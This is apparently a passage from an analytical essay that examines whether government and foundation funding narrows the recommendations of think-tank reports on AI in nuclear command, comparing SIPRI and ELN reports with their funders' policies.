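Recommendations are a better test of influence than dates. A reader can compare what researchers asked governments to do with what their funders already wanted, and can look for options that nobody proposed. In *No such thing as a free donation* (*International Relations*, December 2022), Egeland and Pelopidas found arms makers among the IISS's donors and also asked how money might narrow the options researchers propose across the whole field.

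### A survey of 45 think tanks

Egeland and Pelopidas wanted to test Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka's claim that institutions which support the existing nuclear order get money and political support, while those that question it don't. They took the top 40 foreign policy institutes and the top 40 defence institutes from a University of Pennsylvania ranking for 2017. Many appeared on both lists, which left 53. They dropped seven because their websites had too little about funding, and Transparency International because it works mainly on corruption. SIPRI, the IISS, Chatham House and IFRI were among the remaining 45.

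Egeland and Pelopidas then searched donor lists and annual reports, mostly from around 2018 and 2019, for companies that build or maintain nuclear weapon systems and governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence. The second group had 39 members because it included states that rely on an ally's weapons. The researchers counted money from embassies, armed forces, and foreign and defence ministries, but not from research councils or aid agencies.

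Of the 45 leading institutes, 58% listed money from such companies, 91% from such governments and 56% from both. Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that all 45 took money from at least one of the two, but their percentages give 93% (58 plus 91 minus 56), or about 42 institutes. The other three may be among the nine institutes, including the Chinese and Russian ones, that have formal ties to a government that relies on nuclear deterrence.

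Chatham House listed between $223,000 and $467,000 in funding from companies with nuclear business, and between about $2 million and $4.5 million from governments that rely on deterrence. IFRI's donors included Airbus, the missile maker MBDA, and the governments of France, the United States, Russia and China.

By this definition, all the German money behind SIPRI's studies comes from an interested party, because Germany belongs to NATO. Swedish money did not count when Egeland and Pelopidas did their survey, but it would now that Sweden has joined NATO, at least where the foreign ministry pays it directly. SIPRI's main donor thus became an interested party without changing its grants. The definition identifies what a donor might want, but showing whether the donor acted on it requires other evidence.

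### Censorship, self-censorship and perspective filtering

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed 13 people in 2020 and 2021. Nine were current or former think tank staff. The other four managed grants, two of them for governments, one for a weapons company and one for a foundation. From these interviews they identified three ways funders affect research.

Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that direct censorship, in which a funder or a manager acting with the funder in mind suppresses a piece of work, was fairly rare. One former senior researcher said that a director had cancelled a whole project under pressure from its main funder. Another interviewee blamed politics for the closure of a think tank that had criticised nuclear deterrence and whose biggest donor, a nuclear umbrella state, had suddenly withdrawn its grants. Egeland and Pelopidas heard only the researchers' side of these stories.

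Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it, and one said it happened "all the time". They softened their language or, more often, avoided a topic that a present or future donor might dislike.

A former grant manager at the foreign ministry of an umbrella state said that the ministry deterred criticism mainly through its power to refuse the next grant. The manager also said that for several years the ministry had supported cautious, "step-by-step" arms control thinkers and tried to keep away from the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its members to possess, use or host nuclear weapons.

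Egeland and Pelopidas consider perspective filtering the most important of the three. It works without anyone changing a sentence in a report. Funders pay for the questions that interest them, so institutes that ask those questions grow, and those that ask others shrink or never start. Analysts at a well-funded institute may sincerely believe everything they write, but funding decisions have already determined which analysts have jobs and which projects have budgets.

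A few interviewees described protections against funder influence. One thought that having many donors gave researchers more freedom, though another said it forced them to water everything down to a consensus that no donor would mind. A third was reassured that their institute's main funder could not easily withdraw its money.

### How far the survey reaches

The donor lists are now seven or eight years old. Egeland and Pelopidas chose general foreign-policy institutes over specialised nuclear ones, and they could not tell from their data whether a donation went to an institute's nuclear researchers or to another department. Earlier interviewees recommended some of the later ones, which may have led Egeland and Pelopidas to people with grievances, and they did not claim that the 13 interviewees represented the profession.

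A more basic difficulty is that nearly every institute in the sample took the money, so too few refused it to show whether the funded ones write differently. Egeland and Pelopidas mention one organisation outside the sample, the magazine *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that accepts no money from governments or companies involved in nuclear weapons. But they argue that the magazine is affected too, because funded institutes have shaped the debate it takes part in. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because even an independent publisher's conventional views would count as evidence for it.

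Egeland and Pelopidas present their article as showing that Craig and Ruzicka's claim is plausible, without proving it. In their summary, they say they are worried about the whole community of analysts, and that they value and rely on the work of many of the institutes they surveyed. The study therefore gives a good reason to check the reports on AI and nuclear weapons for missing options, but it is not evidence that any particular report is biased.

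### What five reports recommended

The table below compares five reports from SIPRI and the ELN. For the 2020 report, it uses the measures from SIPRI's press release. The report has a chapter on mitigation and may contain others. For the February 2025 brief, it covers the summary and the three recommendations.

| | SIPRI, June 2020 | ELN, November 2023 | ELN, February 2025 | SIPRI, March 2025 | SIPRI, October 2025 |
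|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Carnegie Corporation | US State Department | European Union | Probably German Federal Foreign Office | German Federal Foreign Office |
| Pledge of human control | Not announced | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency or confidence-building | Yes | Yes | Dialogue | Yes | Yes |
| Testing standards | Joint work on AI safety | Yes | Research on risky uses | Yes | Yes |
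| Halt or limit on AI in some functions | "Concrete limits" | Moratorium on high-risk models | Thresholds | Red lines | Ban on autonomous nuclear weapons |
| Lower alert or no first use | Not announced | No | No | No | No |
| Joining the prohibition treaty | Not announced | No | No | No | No |
| Duties for NATO or states hosting US weapons | Not announced | No | No | No | No |

The strictest proposal came from Saltini in 2023. She designed a framework for scoring AI systems on two scales. The first measures the technology itself, for instance whether engineers can understand its output and how often it confidently gives wrong answers. The second measures where a state would put it:

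- Low impact: monitoring the condition of equipment, choosing communication paths, training.
- Moderate impact: analysing sensor data, logistics, cyber defence.
- High impact: suggesting courses of action in a crisis, spotting preparations for a launch, identifying targets.
- Very high impact: retaliating autonomously.

The score also rises with how much work the system does without human supervision. Saltini wanted a P5 moratorium on using cutting-edge deep-learning models in the riskiest areas until engineers could fully interpret them and had solved their technical problems. Applied literally, that condition could keep the moratorium in force for decades. She also proposed a shared laboratory where states would test one another's AI applications for weaknesses, which would require rivals to reveal a good deal about their systems.

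SIPRI's October 2025 report has the longest list of recommendations. Su and colleagues proposed that nuclear-armed states ban autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They suggested that the ban might have to cover every uncrewed platform able to carry nuclear weapons, so that no state could evade it by calling a system conventional. They also wanted official safety reviews of nuclear forces to include AI failures, and AI systems to have a shutdown mechanism. Finally, they recommended hotlines for incidents involving AI, perhaps starting with India and Pakistan.

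For encounters at sea and in the air, they looked to two US-Soviet agreements, from 1972 and 1989, that set rules of conduct for armed forces operating close to each other. Similar rules could cover provocative uses of AI, such as tracking submarines or capturing satellite images of naval bases.

SIPRI had already suggested in March 2025 that friendly states start by agreeing on ways to test military AI. They could later share test results with others, set up joint data centres and agree not to corrupt the data that safety depends on.

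The most telling gap in Su and colleagues' recommendations is about launch on warning. They call it a "destabilizing posture" and warn that AI may push states to adopt it. Yet they don't take the obvious step of asking states to renounce it, or at least to keep fewer missiles ready to fire. They ask states to change the AI, the rules for testing it and the channels for discussing it, but not their nuclear strategy.

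NATO is almost as absent. Su and colleagues mention extended deterrence, the promise of nuclear protection for allies, in one clause, as a reason to widen the declaration on human control beyond the nuclear-armed states. They don't discuss what governments that host American nuclear bombs, or train crews to deliver them, should find out about the AI in the systems that would be used to order a nuclear strike.

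### The recommendations beside the funders' policies

The State Department paid for Saltini's 2023 report, which recommended that the P5 commit to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. The United States had already made that commitment when it funded the report. Saltini also suggested discussing AI risks in Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, an initiative the United States had created, and said her framework was in line with President Biden's executive order on AI.

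American money did not, however, stop Saltini from proposing a moratorium that the American military was unlikely to want. It would have kept the newest models out of the most sensitive parts of decision support and targeting, and she had listed official American sources that saw value in AI for both. She also reported in her 2025 brief that General Cotton, while head of US Strategic Command, said the United States was considering "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernising its nuclear command systems.

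The bureau that paid her may not have minded, since its job, unlike the military's, is arms control. A former grant manager at the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed state told Egeland and Pelopidas that rival factions in a government had sometimes funded different think tanks. The same bureau had paid Wehsener and colleagues, whose advice was more modest.

The European Union paid for Saltini's brief of February 2025, which she wrote for a seminar of the EU's think tank consortium. She recommended that the EU lead international discussion of AI and nuclear risk, especially at the REAIM summits, bring the subject into the Non-Proliferation Treaty framework, and commission research on high-risk uses. These recommendations suited the EU well because dialogue and research are among the few things all its members can support. France is nuclear-armed, most other members rely on American weapons,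 and Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined the prohibition treaty. The third recommendation would also have the EU pay for more research of the kind the consortium does.

The moratorium is not among the three, although Saltini had still argued for it in Vienna less than a year earlier. The new audience explains this better than the new funder does, because the EU has no nuclear weapons and could not impose a moratorium on anyone. In the body of the brief she still calls current deep-learning models unfit for the nuclear domain, so she had not changed her mind about the danger.

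Germany relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, has long taken part in NATO's nuclear sharing and has not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the measures in SIPRI's October 2025 report would change these policies. Even a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would not affect allied aircraft, because they have crews. But a recommendation about states that host American nuclear weapons would have been awkward for the German ministry that paid for the report.

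But the report did not simply follow German policy. Su and colleagues suggested that the UN's disarmament bodies start a study of AI and nuclear weapons, and they raised the possibility of a dedicated UN working group later. That same month Germany abstained even on keeping the subject on the First Committee's agenda. German interests could explain why the report did not discuss host states, but they hardly explain why it did not discuss alert levels. Germany has no nuclear missiles of its own to stand down, so a call for lower alert levels would not have embarrassed it much.

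The Carnegie Corporation is a private foundation with no arsenal, alliance or UN vote, so it has no nuclear policy like a government's to compare with SIPRI's 2020 report. Egeland and Pelopidas don't count foundations as parties with an interest in nuclear weapons, but they note that large foundations are wary of seeming partisan, which could also discourage proposals for radical disarmament.

### SIPRI before and after the German money

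SIPRI's change of funder is close to a natural experiment. An American foundation paid for its work up to 2020, and the German foreign ministry paid for the studies of September 2024 and October 2025. If government funding makes institutes more cautious, SIPRI's 2025 recommendations should be milder than those of 2020.

According to SIPRI's press release, Boulanin and colleagues proposed in 2020 that nuclear-armed states be more open about their AI programmes, work together on AI safety, explore AI as a tool of arms control and agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces. Five years later, Su and colleagues made very similar recommendations on every point. Their German-funded report is also more specific about limits, since it names a whole class of weapon to ban.

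Four other things changed between the two reports:

- Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought talks among the P5 almost to a standstill. That made ambitious proposals look less realistic, whoever was paying.
- Large language models appeared and gave researchers more urgent reasons to recommend testing standards.
- Governments began to make promises about human control in 2022. Researchers in 2025 could build on an official text that did not exist in 2020.
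- The authors were mostly different. Only Saalman and Su worked on both reports.

These changes could have hidden an effect of the funding. German money might have made the 2025 report more cautious while advances in AI made it bolder, and the two could have cancelled out. The continuity may also come from Saalman and Su.

The two funders also overlapped, supporting closely related work at SIPRI for a while. Carnegie probably funded Chernavskikh and Palayer's June 2025 paper. Their idea of requiring several people's approval comes closer to changing how states launch nuclear weapons than anything Su and colleagues recommended four months later. But this is only one difference between two papers on different subjects, and Chernavskikh worked on both.

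Egeland and Pelopidas note that in 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations active in nuclear policy, announced that it would stop funding the subject. They expected governments and arms companies to gain influence as a result. MacArthur had not funded SIPRI's AI project, but its departure probably left more institutes competing for the remaining foundation money and made ministries more important to all of them as funders.

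The result is consistent with perspective filtering, but also with funding having no effect. Both the foundation and the ministry may prefer measures that leave deterrence alone, so moving from one to the other would change little. A better test would compare these reports with a study of AI and nuclear weapons paid for by a government that belongs to the prohibition treaty, such as Austria or Ireland.

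### Explanations that do not depend on money

The researchers' shared background may account for much of the pattern. Arms control specialists have spent decades making deterrence less dangerous without abolishing it. Their central concept, strategic stability, reinforces this approach, because a world with thousands of well-protected warheads could count as stable. Researchers who start from that concept tend to look for threats to stability and recommend removing them.

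Egeland and Pelopidas take this explanation seriously and allow that professional norms may matter as well as money. They cite Carina Meyn, who found in interviews that nuclear analysts broadly agree on what counts as serious scholarship. They also ask how those norms became established. If the same governments and foundations have paid for most analysts' training, fellowships and first jobs, then the analysts' shared beliefs are partly a result of earlier funding, though nobody has measured how much.

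Another explanation is that researchers recommend what diplomats can use. SIPRI wrote in March 2025 that, in the short to medium term, nuclear-armed states would accept international rules on AI and nuclear weapons only if the rules avoided fundamental changes to strategy. In October, a SIPRI paper that called its approach "pragmatic" in the title set aside blanket prohibitions as unlikely and recommended starting with an easily achievable goal. This explains why the recommendations leave out posture changes better than German policy does, because nuclear-armed states are the ones that would have to lower their alert levels.

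Pragmatism also has drawbacks. Governments had already accepted human control by 2025, so asking them to reaffirm it demanded little. Saltini proposed a moratorium that no nuclear-armed state had asked for, and it gave others something definite to argue with. An institute that drops every idea governments would refuse can no longer tell them what the danger requires. Su and colleagues could have said that ending launch on warning would be the most direct remedy, and explained why they expected no government to agree, without making the report less practical.

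Lack of access also explains why many recommendations are worded so generally. Researchers who don't know which AI systems a state has in its nuclear command cannot write technical limits for them, so they ask for "red lines" and leave states to define them. They have a reason to favour transparency too, since it would make their work easier. But secrecy cannot explain why they say so little about alert levels, no first use or nuclear sharing, because the main outlines of all three are public and people have argued about them for decades.

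The choice of subject may also explain why the studies of AI leave out nuclear sharing. A team asked to study AI will recommend measures about AI, and may regard nuclear doctrine as someone else's topic. In a separate European Leadership Network (ELN) paper, *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2026), Jana Baldus argues that policy shifts are entrenching opposed positions on nuclear deterrence, especially on extended deterrence and nuclear sharing. The British, German and Norwegian foreign ministries all fund the ELN and evidently did not prevent this, so nuclear sharing is unlikely to be a forbidden subject there. Dividing the work into separate projects, each with its own question and grant, is enough to keep it out of the studies of AI.

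### Defences of the institutes' independence

Openness about grants is the institutes' most common defence, and SIPRI's record is good. Egeland and Pelopidas list it among the small minority of institutes in their sample that published complete information on the sources and size of their grants. Disclosure made it possible to compare funders with recommendations, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Egeland and Pelopidas note that in some circumstances it has had perverse effects. They add that news organisations seldom mention an institute's funders when they quote its work, so the information rarely reaches the public.

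Disclaimers protect an institute and its funder from blame for what a researcher writes, but they don't protect the researcher from the funder. The ELN published Saltini's 2025 brief with its usual disclaimer and another on behalf of the EU. It also needed permission from the EU's diplomatic service to republish the brief. Nothing suggests that the service asked for changes, but it could have kept the brief from a wider audience by refusing.

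Outside review is more useful, because a reviewer can object to a misread document or a weak inference before publication. But reviewers are less likely to notice a missing option if they work in the same field and share its assumptions. A specialist on the prohibition treaty or a former officer from a base that hosts American weapons might ask different questions.

The best argument for close ties to governments is that they produce knowledge. Egeland and Pelopidas concede that such ties may help the analysis, depending on the question. Close ties probably do help in studying AI in nuclear command, since so little about it is public. Su and colleagues reported, for example, that officials from states without nuclear weapons had said in closed meetings that they feared promises of human control would make it seem legitimate for a human to order a nuclear strike. This fear helps to explain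 why the sentence about nuclear weapons disappeared from the American declaration of 2023, and outsiders could hardly have learned of it from the published text.

The example also counts against the idea that access makes researchers repeat what nuclear-armed states say. Su and colleagues used their access to report an objection to the principle those states most like to endorse. SIPRI's March 2025 paper, probably funded by a government under the American nuclear umbrella, says it is hard to imagine any use of nuclear weapons that would not violate international law or another state's sovereignty. It also quotes the Red Cross's view that lawful use is extremely doubtful. Both points appear in the analysis, but neither led to a recommendation.

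### SIPRI's own test for undue influence

Blanchard and Bruun's SIPRI essay on industry covers a similar problem, regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over the rules. Their test is whether policymakers deal with industry from "a position of informed authority", which means setting the terms on which companies take part and being able to judge what they say.

Blanchard and Bruun wrote about states and companies and did not apply the test to research institutes. A ministry that funds a study also differs from a company facing regulation, because it may have no stake in the answer and may want to know it. Still, both halves of the test make sense for an institute that depends on governments for money and information.

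SIPRI's rules on donors protect its findings, but a project grant fixes the subject before the research begins. SIPRI therefore has strong control over its conclusions and much less over its choice of questions, which is where Egeland and Pelopidas expect funders to have the most influence.

The institute can judge what it hears about policy, as Saalman's close reading of the Chinese white paper showed. It mostly cannot judge claims about the machines themselves, because its researchers can only compare a government's claims with other public statements, many of them from the same government.

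Reliance on government funding and lack of access to nuclear command systems can reinforce each other. An institute that could inspect a command system would find its own research questions, including some that no ministry had thought to fund. Without that access, researchers depend on officials to tell them where the problems are, and officials are more likely to mention unreliable software than the policy of keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes.
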